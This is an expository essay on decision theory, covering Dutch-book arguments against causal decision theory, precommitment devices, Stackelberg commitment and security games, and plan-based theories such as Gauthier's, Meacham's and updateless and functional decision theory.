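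Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by putting the extra offer before the sale. No trade follows Tuesday's purchase, so the buyer has no later trade to foresee on Tuesday. It pays the 20 cents on Monday because it foresees Tuesday's purchase. A naive buyer would turn down Monday's offer because it thinks one of the boxes is worth at least 50 cents more than its price. It would then buy a box on Tuesday, losing $1 three times out of four and gaining $2 one time in four.

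CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate an expected loss, so a causalist could dispute the claim that the buyer loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore wanted a guaranteed loss. With a perfect predictor, the loss would be guaranteed even without the Monday offer, because the buyer would pay $1 for an empty box every time. That problem involves a single choice and no earlier plan to abandon, so an agent can be exploitable without being dynamically inconsistent.

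A bookmaker may also gain very little from an inconsistency. *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that an agent can be exploited whenever its causal and evidential expectations for an act differ, but that its loss is proportional to the probability that it performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, the two expectations differ for one-boxing, but a CDT agent that is almost certain to take both boxes would lose almost nothing to a bookmaker who exploited the difference.

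### How well the seller must predict

A causalist may reply that nobody can predict her well enough to make these offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any accuracy above one half is enough. A CDT buyer will buy one of the two boxes, so a seller who guessed at random would be right half the time. Suppose the seller is instead right with probability 1/2 + *e* and puts *X* dollars in the box she expects the buyer to leave behind.

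For the scheme to work, the buyer must want a box. It always gives at least one of them an even chance or better of holding money, so that box is worth at least *X*/2. At a price of $1, the buyer is sure to want a box if:

*X*/2 > $1, so *X* > $2

The seller must also make a profit. The box the buyer takes contains money only if her forecast was wrong, which has a probability of 1/2 − *e*. She therefore needs:

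(1/2 − *e*) × *X* < $1, so *X* < $2/(1 − 2*e*)

If *e* is zero, the two limits are equal and no prize works, but if *e* is even slightly above zero, any prize between them works. Her average profit on each sale is $1 − (1/2 − *e*) × *X*, which rises towards 2*e* dollars as she lowers the prize towards $2.

| Seller's accuracy | Prize must be between | Average profit per sale is just under |
|---|---|---|
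| 51% | $2.00 and $2.04 | 2 cents |
| 55% | $2.00 and $2.22 | 10 cents |
| 75% | $2.00 and $4.00 | 50 cents |

The causalist would therefore have to be completely unpredictable, and hardly anyone is. She could say that people with predictable habits aren't really following CDT, because following it includes outguessing the seller or acting randomly enough to defeat her. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this goes too far, because it implies that a deterministic program whose source code the seller has read could never follow CDT. A buyer who can flip a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict is harder to exploit, unless the seller also penalises the buyer for using the coin.

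Another reply is that CDT wasn't designed for such cases, so testing it on them is as irrelevant as testing how a car "performs underwater". Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can say little against this. But the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages.

Another possible objection is that the seller has inside information. A bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book should know no more than the victim, but this seller knows what she put in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer deal with this by having someone else make the forecast, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside.

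It is less clear that the seller gains by making the Monday offer. The buyer will pay up to 25 cents on Monday because it expects to lose that much on Tuesday. But the seller expects to make the same amount on Tuesday, so she has a reason to make the offer only if she prefers a certain 20 cents to an expected 25. The incentive to exploit the buyer comes from the sale of the boxes, where the buyer loses money only on average.

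### What the agent could have avoided

A plan to refuse both offers would have saved the buyer 20 cents. But on Monday the buyer can only pay or refuse, and paying is the only way to stop itself from buying a box the next day.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* separates two principles. One forbids an act if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. The other forbids a sequence of choices on the same grounds, and Ahmed thinks both principles have the same motivation. Schwarz accepts the principle for acts but rejects it for sequences, since an agent controls only its present act. Even so, he thinks one might expect the sequential principle to hold for an agent that keeps the same basic desires, updates by conditionalisation and knows that it will choose rationally later. The agent in Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case seems to meet these conditions and the principle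 still fails, which is why Schwarz calls the case a puzzle.

A variant from Oesterheld and Conitzer makes Schwarz's position easier to accept. In it, the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. She shares his bank account, his beliefs and his decision theory, and she pays 20 cents to stop him from buying a box. This seems sensible, because she can't make his choice for him. If the buyer has no more control on Monday than she does over what he will do on Tuesday, it is just as sensible for him to pay.

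But this only shifts the blame to Tuesday's purchase. The couple lose 20 cents because she expects him to buy something that loses money on average. A man who pays to have his whisky locked away also protects himself from a later choice, but he can call that choice a lapse. A causalist can't call the purchase a lapse if CDT recommends it, so it matters a good deal that Schwarz denies CDT recommends it.

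In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni questions whether there is a single agent to blame. The essay draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, under which a person at different times is no more a unified decision-maker than several different people are. On this view, a sequence of choices is irrational only if at least one of the choices is. Someone who accepts this still has to assess the single purchase on Tuesday, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think that purchase is enough to raise a problem for CDT.

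### Losing money and winning less

Followers of one theory can end up richer in some problems without this showing that the others did anything wrong. Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories, some cases favour each. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can do best in every case, since someone could always offer a prize for following a different one. They object only to voluntary losses, where the agent could have walked away without losing anything. In Weatherson's coin game, a follower of EDT averages 42 instead of 127, but none of the payoffs is negative, so the opponent cannot use the game to take money from the player.

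A causalist can complain that the Adversarial Offer is biased too. A seller who expects the buyer to buy nothing fills both boxes, so followers of EDT usually turn down two boxes with $3 in each. Followers of CDT usually face one full box and one empty one, and buy the empty one. The seller does treat them worse, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. But this doesn't explain why followers of CDT should pay for a box when they could leave with their money.

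Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books. It would be odd to accept those arguments and then ignore similar ones against CDT.

A sure loss doesn't show which mistake led to it. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* examines theorems under which an agent avoids sure losses over time if and only if it conditionalises. These theorems assume that the things the agent might learn are incompatible with one another. Without this assumption, even an agent that conditionalises can suffer a sure loss.

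The Monty Hall puzzle can illustrate this. A prize is equally likely to be behind door A, B or C. The host will truthfully tell a contestant either "not B" or "not C", tossing a coin if both are true. If the contestant conditionalises on the bare fact that the prize is not behind B, their probability for A rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if the host rules out C. Before the host speaks, a bookmaker can pay the contestant $2 for a ticket that is worth $6 if the prize is behind A. Afterward, the bookmaker can sell the ticket back for $3, so the contestant loses $1 wherever the prize is.

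The contestant's mistake was to ignore how the host chose what to say. Conditionalising on the fact that the host said "not B" leaves the probability of A at 1/3. One can explain this error without mentioning bets, which only make it visible.

Other sure losses don't reveal such a clear mistake. Suppose someone can't rank a holiday in Rome against a holiday in Oslo, and a $50 difference in price wouldn't settle it. She swaps Rome for Oslo, and later pays $50 to swap back. She never accepts anything she considers worse than what she has, but she ends up with her original holiday and $50 less. Someone who thinks both swaps were reasonable must reject the fourth premise or add an exception for options that the agent can't compare.

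### When a change of mind is excusable

To decide whether an inconsistency is a mistake, Oesterheld and Conitzer look at what happens between the choices. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can excuse its change of mind by pointing to its loss of causal control over the closed box. When the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent can point to its loss of evidential control. The buyer in the opt-out case loses neither kind of control between Monday and Tuesday, so Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this inconsistency much harder to excuse.

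They also consider it worse because it leads to a Dutch book, whereas people who defend other inconsistencies often argue that theirs do not. But an excusable inconsistency can lead to a Dutch book too. In XOR Blackmail, an EDT homeowner's plan is evidence about whether the letter will come, and it stops being evidence about this once the letter has arrived. Suppose that, before then, the sender offers never to write in return for $900. Assume that the sender's forecasts are perfect and that accepting the offer is not evidence about termites. The owner's costs are:

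| Plan | Sound house (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the offer and refuse any letter | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Decline the offer and pay if a letter comes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Pay $900 for no letter | $900 | $1,000,900 | $10,900 |

The owner knows that EDT will recommend paying if a letter comes, so the choice is between an expected loss of $10,990 and one of $10,900. The owner pays the $900 and, whether or not there are termites, ends up $900 poorer than if they had declined the offer and ignored any letter. As with the boxes, the sender would have made more on average ($990) if the owner had declined.

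The sender of the original letter doesn't need to be very accurate either. If the sender predicts the owner's response correctly 55% of the time, the chance of termites after a letter is about 0.8% for an owner who pays and 1.2% for one who refuses. With $1,000,000 at stake, that difference is worth about $4,000 under EDT, so EDT still recommends paying the $1,000. However, the sender must also know whether the house has termites, while the seller of the boxes only has to predict the buyer.

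The opt-out case therefore shares its sure loss with the excusable cases. It differs from them in that nothing relevant seems to happen between Monday and Tuesday, though a causalist can dispute even this. On Tuesday the buyer can decide whether to buy, which it couldn't do on Monday, and Schwarz thinks that what an agent can control is decisive. Anyone who agrees with Ahmed that agents have no special perspective on their own acts will answer that this new control doesn't change the chance that a purchased box is empty, which returns the two sides to their disagreement about Newcomb's problem.

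### Theories with the same problem

Sure losses are a poor reason to prefer EDT to CDT if EDT's followers can suffer them too. In a 2018 talk, *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus used an example from Skyrms to argue that evidentialists "fare little better" than causalists at staying consistent. The 2024 paper of the same name extends the problem to every theory that satisfies the paper's two postulates, under the same assumptions about belief that cause the problem for CDT and EDT.

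*Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper that PhilPeople lists among Rothfus's publications, contains a separate impossibility result about two other principles:

- An agent should never use the value of events that are inconsistent with its evidence to assess what to do.
- If an agent knows what a better-informed version of itself would do, it should already do the same.

The paper proves that no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree. In the baseball bet, EDT violates the second principle because the agent at first prefers to bet on the Yankees, even though it knows that either announcement will make it bet on the Red Sox. To stick with the Yankees after the announcement, it would have to give weight to outcomes that the announcement has ruled out, which the first principle forbids.

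The 2024 result makes it harder to object to one particular theory for being dynamically inconsistent, because any replacement that satisfies the postulates will be inconsistent in the same circumstances, but it doesn't make the losses harmless. Someone confident that a rational agent never accepts an avoidable sure loss could conclude that one of the postulates is false, while someone more confident of the postulates could conclude that rationality doesn't require dynamic consistency.

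One could also reject the assumptions about belief. Rothfus's *Academic CV* summarises a 2020 dissertation that defends the principle of Autonomy, which requires rational agents to treat their acts as evidence only for what those acts cause. Rothfus shows how to turn a causalist's violations of Autonomy into dynamic inconsistencies, and proves that causalists who respect it are consistent. For agents who respect Autonomy, CDT and EDT recommend the same acts. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz reports that other philosophers have made similar suggestions, and discusses the view that agents should treat the acts they are considering as evidentially independent of the past.

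In the opt-out case, a buyer that respected Autonomy would have to believe on both days that its purchase is not evidence about Sunday's forecast. On Monday it would expect to gain at least 50 cents from the boxes, so it would refuse to pay the 20 cents, and on Tuesday it would buy a box as planned. Its choices would be consistent, but the seller would still make an average of 25 cents from it if her forecasts remained right 75% of the time.

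## Precommitment devices and what they are worth

An agent that expects to abandon a good plan can sometimes prevent this by precommitting, which means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Ulysses removes an option by having his crew tie him to the mast. A dieter attaches a penalty when she gives a friend $500 to keep if she misses her target weight. A gambler who lets his sister run his bank account hands the choice to someone else.

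Ulysses' ropes work even if the sirens don't know about them, because he only wants to control himself. A device meant to change what other agents do works only if they can observe it, its user can't undo it, and it is in place before they act or make their predictions. The device that forces an agent to one-box is therefore worth nothing to a follower of CDT once the predictor's scan is over.

### Threats, promises and bets

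Extra options rarely hurt someone choosing alone, but they can hurt a negotiator. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls having the idea as a graduate student that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Suppose a buyer values a house at $300,000, the owner would sell it for as little as $200,000, and both know this. Any price in between would suit them both, so these values alone don't determine the price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $90,000 if he pays more than $210,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the owner must accept $210,000 or lose the sale. A $60,000 bet would be too small, because the buyer would still gain from any price below $240,000 and the owner could hold out for nearly that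 much.

The owner can use the same tactic. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024), both sides try to commit themselves to demands, and each loses something by backing down. They agree at once if their demands are compatible; otherwise, agreement is delayed until one side accepts that loss and concedes.

A threat is a commitment to harm someone if they do the wrong thing, even though doing so also hurts the agent. A promise is a commitment to reward them if they do the right thing. Both need binding because by the time the agent has to deliver, the other person has already acted, and delivering can no longer influence them. Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* discusses a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but would have no reason to keep quiet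 once free. Schelling suggests that the victim could let the kidnapper witness something shameful enough to be used for blackmail.

### One game, several devices

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a small game to show what commitment is worth. The version here adds 1 to each of Row's payoffs, which leaves the reasoning unchanged. Row chooses Up or Down, Column chooses Left or Right, and each cell gives Row's payoff first:

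| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row gets 1 more from Up than from Down, whatever Column does. Column therefore expects Up and chooses Left, and Row gets 2. If Row binds itself to Down and Column sees this, Column chooses Right and Row gets 3.

Once Column has chosen Right, Row would like to switch to Up and collect 4. Column would foresee the switch and choose Left, so Row can't get the 3 just by announcing that it will play Down.

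Row could commit to Down with any of the three kinds of device. It could disable its Up button, hire a manager who is paid only for playing Down, or leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it for playing Up. The deposit has to be more than 1, because Row would gain 1 by switching to Up.

Row can also pay the penalty to Column. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who can commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Suppose Row commits to pay Column 1.01 if the outcome is Up and Right. Right is now better for Column whatever Row does. Since Row expects Right, it would get 2.99 from Up and 3 from Down, so it plays Down and never has to pay.

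### Committing to a mixed strategy

Row can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which selects among acts with set probabilities. If Row plays Up with probability *p* and Down otherwise, Column expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right. Column therefore chooses Right as long as *p* is below one half, and Row's average payoff is:

*p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 + *p*

At *p* = 0.49, Row gets 3.49. At *p* = 0.5, Column is indifferent between Left and Right, and Row gets 3.5 if Column chooses Right but only 1.5 if Column chooses Left.

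Column must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If Row tossed a coin and then visibly bound itself to whichever act came up, Column would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. Row would average 2.5, less than it gets by committing to Down.

The standard solution assumes that a follower with several best replies chooses the one the leader prefers. One defence of this assumption is that the leader can usually adjust the mixture slightly, as Row does at 0.49, and lose almost nothing. But *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this kind of fragility is normal. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 there is a single best commitment. It is either a single act to which the follower has only one best reply, or a mixture to which the follower has another best reply that hurts the leader.

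A small adjustment helps only against a follower who never makes small mistakes. At *p* = 0.49, Column loses 0.02 by choosing Left, but that choice cuts Row's payoff from 3.49 to 1.49. If Row thinks Column might overlook any loss smaller than 0.2, it should lower *p* to 0.4 and accept a payoff of 3.4.

According to *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), a leader who can commit to any mixture of acts never does worse than in an ordinary equilibrium of the game, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. A leader who can commit only to single acts can be at a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to rock loses every round. The best commitment is to play each move a third of the time, which brings no advantage over choosing at the same moment as the opponent. Conitzer points out that even the best commitment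 brings no such advantage in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. By contrast, commitment helps Row because both players prefer Down and Right to Down and Left.

### When the other side may not be looking

Committing to a mixture has practical uses. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that randomised checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and another that assigned air marshals to flights. Both programs assume that attackers watch the patrols long enough to learn the probabilities, because an attacker who doesn't watch can't respond to the commitment.

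In Row's game, this can make binding worse than not binding. Suppose Column sees Row's commitment with probability *q*, and otherwise expects Up and chooses Left. If Row commits to Down, it averages 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, which beats the 2 it would get without binding only if *q* is above one half. A commitment close to the even mix averages about 1.5 + 2*q*, which beats 2 if *q* is above roughly a quarter.

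Defenders are often in a better position than Row. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy, so she can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. The main condition is that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can hit several targets at once.

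### Governments that change their minds

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied similar reasoning to governments in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, defences will then be worth their cost. People foresee this and build. The government ends up paying for defences, though it would have preferred an empty flood plain.

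Kydland and Prescott's argument about inflation has the same structure as Row's game. Row is the government, which can let prices rise (Up) or keep them steady (Down). Column is the public, which sets wages in advance and wants to forecast inflation correctly. It can expect inflation (Left) or steady prices (Right). The government most prefers to let prices rise when the public expects them to stay steady, because the surprise temporarily raises employment. The public knows this and expects inflation, so the government gets inflation without the extra jobs. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow and difficult to change, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. People would then have time to adjust their wages, so a change of rule could not surprise them.

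Sometimes a government needs no precommitment device because it can choose a policy that it will have no reason to abandon. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator overseeing a firm, such as an AI developer, that can scale up a risky technology but can't scale it back down. Both learn about the risks as the technology grows and as time passes, and the firm may know more than the regulator. The regulator can cap how far the technology may grow in each period and revise later caps as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows. When there are finitely many possible levels of the technology, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace later.

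Sellers can have the same problem as the government. Suppose one customer would pay $100 for a database and another would pay $40. After selling to the first for $100, the seller would want to cut the price to $40 to sell to the second. The first customer foresees this and waits, so the seller makes $80 from the two of them instead of the $100 it could have made by holding its price.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that artificial agents could solve some problems of this kind by committing to forget. Someone selling a secret can't let a buyer inspect it first, because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. But if the buyer sends a program that runs on sealed hardware, the program can inspect the secret and delete it if there is no sale. The seller can check cryptographically which program is running before revealing anything, so the commitment is observable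 as well as binding. The commitment isn't perfect, because researchers have extracted data from such hardware by measuring things like the timing of its memory use.

### What each theory would pay

CDT and EDT agree on the value of binding in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a version in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. An unbound follower of either theory would take both boxes at that point, so with a 99% accurate predictor it expects only $11,000, as before. One that is bound to leave the $1,000 if the other box is full expects:

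0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Followers of both theories would therefore pay up to $979,010 for the binding. It lets an agent that finds the second box empty take the $1,000, which makes it worth $10 more than a device that always forces the agent to leave the $1,000.

The theories disagree about when it is too late to buy. Suppose the predictor foresees whether the agent will buy the device as well as which boxes it will take:

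| Time of the offer | Most a CDT agent would pay | Most an EDT agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $979,010 | $979,010 |
| After the prediction, before looking | Nothing | $979,010 |
| After looking | Nothing | Nothing |

In the middle row, buying the device can no longer change what is in the second box, but it is still excellent evidence that the box is full.

A CDT agent may never be offered a precommitment device early enough to want it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. At any later time, CDT recommends taking both boxes, so the agent would never want the device.

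### A ride out of the desert

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes the same problem in a more familiar setting. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a passing driver could save her. The traveller can pay a reward only after they reach the city, and she can't lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

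Once the traveller is safely in the city, paying won't bring about anything she wants, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT agrees, because she already knows that she has been rescued, and paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay. If the driver judges honest and dishonest travellers equally well, the traveller's prospects are:

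Unable to bind herself: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Bound to pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

The difference is again $979,010. The rescue corresponds to the full box, and the fare to the $1,000 the agent must leave behind. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. They suspect that people treat the two cases differently because they vividly imagine dying in the desert and feel they owe something to a rescuer.

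A contract enforceable in the city would save the traveller's life and get the driver her $1,000. But someone whose car has just broken down may have no way to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that precommitment takes foresight and can use up resources, and they count this against theories whose followers depend on it. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent's advice to itself can change over time. On their view, the traveller needs a better way to make contracts, not a different decision theory.

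### An agent that rewrites itself

A program that can edit its own code always has a precommitment device. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what a CDT agent would do with this ability. Suppose someone is about to copy the agent and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it won't, because the change would no longer affect the copy. CDT then recommends defecting, and each gets 1.

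Rewriting its own code protects a CDT agent only against predictions that the rewrite can affect, which usually means those made from the code after the change. Suppose a predictor copies an agent's code on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent considers rewriting itself to one-box in future Newcomb problems. The rewrite can influence any predictor that examines the new code, so CDT recommends one-boxing against those predictors. It can't influence a forecast based on Monday's copy, even if the predictor waits until Friday to run it. One-boxing against that forecast looks like a pure loss of $1,000, so the agent writes an exception into its new code and continues to take both boxes in that case.

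People sometimes call the rewritten agent "Son-of-CDT". A contributor to the discussion of *Can you control the past* notes that this agent still takes both boxes when the prediction was made before the rewrite, even if the predictor could foresee the rewrite.

A precommitment may not protect a program from someone who keeps an old copy of its code. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a virus that will cost him and a wealthy trading program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident of being paid. If the program rewrites itself to refuse before he examines its code, he will see that the threat is useless and will not release the virus.

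In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original code and can use it to predict whether the program will rewrite itself. A program disposed to rewrite itself would be safe. But a CDT agent treats his prediction as settled. If he is going to release the virus, the agent loses $100 million if it can still pay him and $150 million if it can't, so it declines to rewrite itself. If it is certain that he expects it to stay as it is, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from rewriting it. Its programmers could have avoided the problem by writing different code at the start, but the agent can't fix it later by reasoning as CDT recommends.

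### What binding costs

A device that prevents an agent from giving in to temptation also prevents it from responding to unexpected events. Suppose Row binds itself to Down, and then, with probability *s*, circumstances change and reduce its payoff from Down by 4. Column still chooses Right, so Row gets 3 if nothing changes and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 4*s*. An unbound Row gets 2, so binding is a mistake if *s* is above one quarter.

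An escape clause can help. If the commitment lapses when circumstances change, and Column can see this before choosing, the players go back to Up and Left in that case. Row's average payoff is then 3 − *s*, which is always at least as good as not binding. But Column must be able to verify the change, because otherwise Row would invoke the clause every time and Column would choose Left.

Other people can also plan around a fixed rule. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) examines followers who hide their real preferences from a leader searching for its best commitment. In Row's game, if Column is honest, Row settles near the even mix and Column gets about 0.5. If Column instead chooses Right only when Row is certain to play Down, and Left otherwise, Row will conclude that it has to commit to Down. Row then gets 3 instead of almost 3.5, and Column gets 1. Column could also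 pretend always to prefer Left. Row would then go back to Up and get 2, losing everything it had gained from commitment, and Column would still get 1.

The traveller's contract has a similar weakness. If she has bound herself to pay $1,000 to anyone who rescues her, someone can make money by disabling her car and then rescuing her. A commitment to pay only for honest rescues would avoid this if she could tell which rescues were honest.

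Committing to refuse blackmail can be expensive too. If the trading program does so, it loses $150 million whenever the researcher releases the virus anyway, through misjudgement or spite. Without the commitment, it would certainly lose $100 million to a researcher who knew it would pay. Refusing is therefore cheaper on average only if the commitment reduces the chance of a release to less than two in three. The commitment would not reduce that chance at all if the researcher had already bound himself to release the virus on anyone who refused.

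## Keeping to a plan without being bound

Binding devices cost money, require foresight and prevent an agent from responding to surprises. An agent that did what it would have bound itself to do could get most of the benefit without the device. But by the time it has to act, others have usually already responded to the plan they predicted, so carrying it out only makes the agent worse off.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, it intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make it ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A scanner reads the agent's intention at midnight, and the billionaire pays in the morning if the intention was there. Once paid, the agent can keep the money without drinking. Kavka ruled out side bets, hypnosis and other outside help in forming the intention.

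Suppose a day's illness is as bad as losing $1,000, and the scanner reads the agent's plan correctly 99% of the time:

Plan to drink if paid: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

Plan not to drink: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The difference is $979,010, as it was for the traveller in the desert. In the afternoon, though, under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pour the toxin away. An agent that foresees this can't sincerely intend to drink. Kavka accepted that result because he thought intentions depend on reasons for acting, and a reward for intending is not a reason to drink.

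### Promises and failed threats

David Gauthier thought a rational agent could drink the toxin. His theory began with an account of cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, provided it does better that way than if nobody cooperated, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier argued that if people can tell the two types apart well enough, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and then to act like one.

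How well constrained maximisers must be able to identify other agents' dispositions depends on the payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward maximisers. If constrained maximisers recognise one another 90% of the time, and both defect when they don't, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if straightforward maximisers fool them less than 30% of the time.

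In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed a general test for plans. An agent should carry out a plan only if it will then be better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since an agent without the plan would not have received the million. Carrying out a threat that failed to deter someone does not pass, because the agent would have been better off never making the threat. Gauthier's agent therefore keeps useful promises but abandons failed threats, even if making the threat was a good gamble.

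### Strategies judged from the start

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) starts with a case that involves no prediction. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is thrown out of Eden and loses 10. Taking any one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so if she regards her choices as independent, CDT and EDT both recommend taking every piece, which leaves her with −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden.

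Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, concluded that the ability to bind oneself is valuable, and that Eve's lack of it is not the fault of the theory she follows. Meacham generalises this into a principle and rejects it, because an agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem. A theory's good advice in that problem doesn't excuse bad advice to an agent that can't bind itself. The excuse would work if every theory led such agents to disaster, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't.

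In his "cohesive" decision theory, a strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem consists of its beliefs, desires and options at the time. The agent ranks strategies by its initial beliefs and desires, then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem:

Cohesive value of a strategy *S* = Σ P₀(*w* given *S*) × u₀(*w*)

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and P₀ and u₀ are the initial probabilities and utilities. "Given *S*" can have either EDT's meaning or CDT's, so the theory has two versions. The agent's evidence still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts after different evidence.

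Unlike Gauthier's proposal and McClennen's resolute choice, Meacham's theory does not require the agent to have made a plan earlier. It also requires no special willpower, only a different standard for judging acts. It therefore permits Eve to stop at some piece, while Gauthier's and McClennen's theories can require her to stop at a particular piece if she planned to.

Some critics asked Meacham why it would be reasonable to act on initial beliefs instead of current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the question assumes the standard theory. On his view, a theory earns support by giving intuitively correct advice, though he admits that his own sometimes doesn't. For example, suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. His theory recommends going because the best strategy is to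 go and not drink.

### Plans within causal decision theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified CDT, which they call policy-CDT. At each choice point, the agent follows the plan that CDT would have committed it to in advance. In their opt-out case, the buyer can plan to pay 20 cents on Monday, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is 20 cents better than paying, whatever the boxes contain, so the buyer no longer suffers a sure loss.

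The buyer may still lose money if it ranks the plans on Monday, after the seller's forecast. Buying one of the boxes then looks at least 50 cents better than refusing everything, so the buyer turns down the opt-out and buys a box on Tuesday, losing 25 cents on average instead of 20 cents for certain. To keep its money, it must rank the plans from a point before the forecast.

In Spencer's two-room case, an agent following Rothfus's plan-based CDT evaluates its later choice as if it were choosing now, so it expects at least $50 from one of the boxes. It therefore enters room 2 instead of taking $35, but the box it picks will usually be empty. As Schwarz points out, the underlying problem is that a plan may maximise causal expected utility only as long as the agent believes it won't choose that plan.

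### Choosing what a function returns

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent thinks of itself as a program that may be running in many places. It assigns probabilities to the worlds that might contain it and never changes them in response to observations. When it receives an input, it works out how all those worlds would go if its program returned each possible output for that input, then returns the output with the best results. In a later version, the agent chooses outputs for all possible inputs together, which helps copies that receive different inputs coordinate.

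In functional decision theory (FDT), a closely related theory from Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If a twin computes the same function, the twin's act also varies with that output, and so does the forecast of a predictor who has an accurate model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but someone who imagines a different correct answer must imagine it on both screens. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

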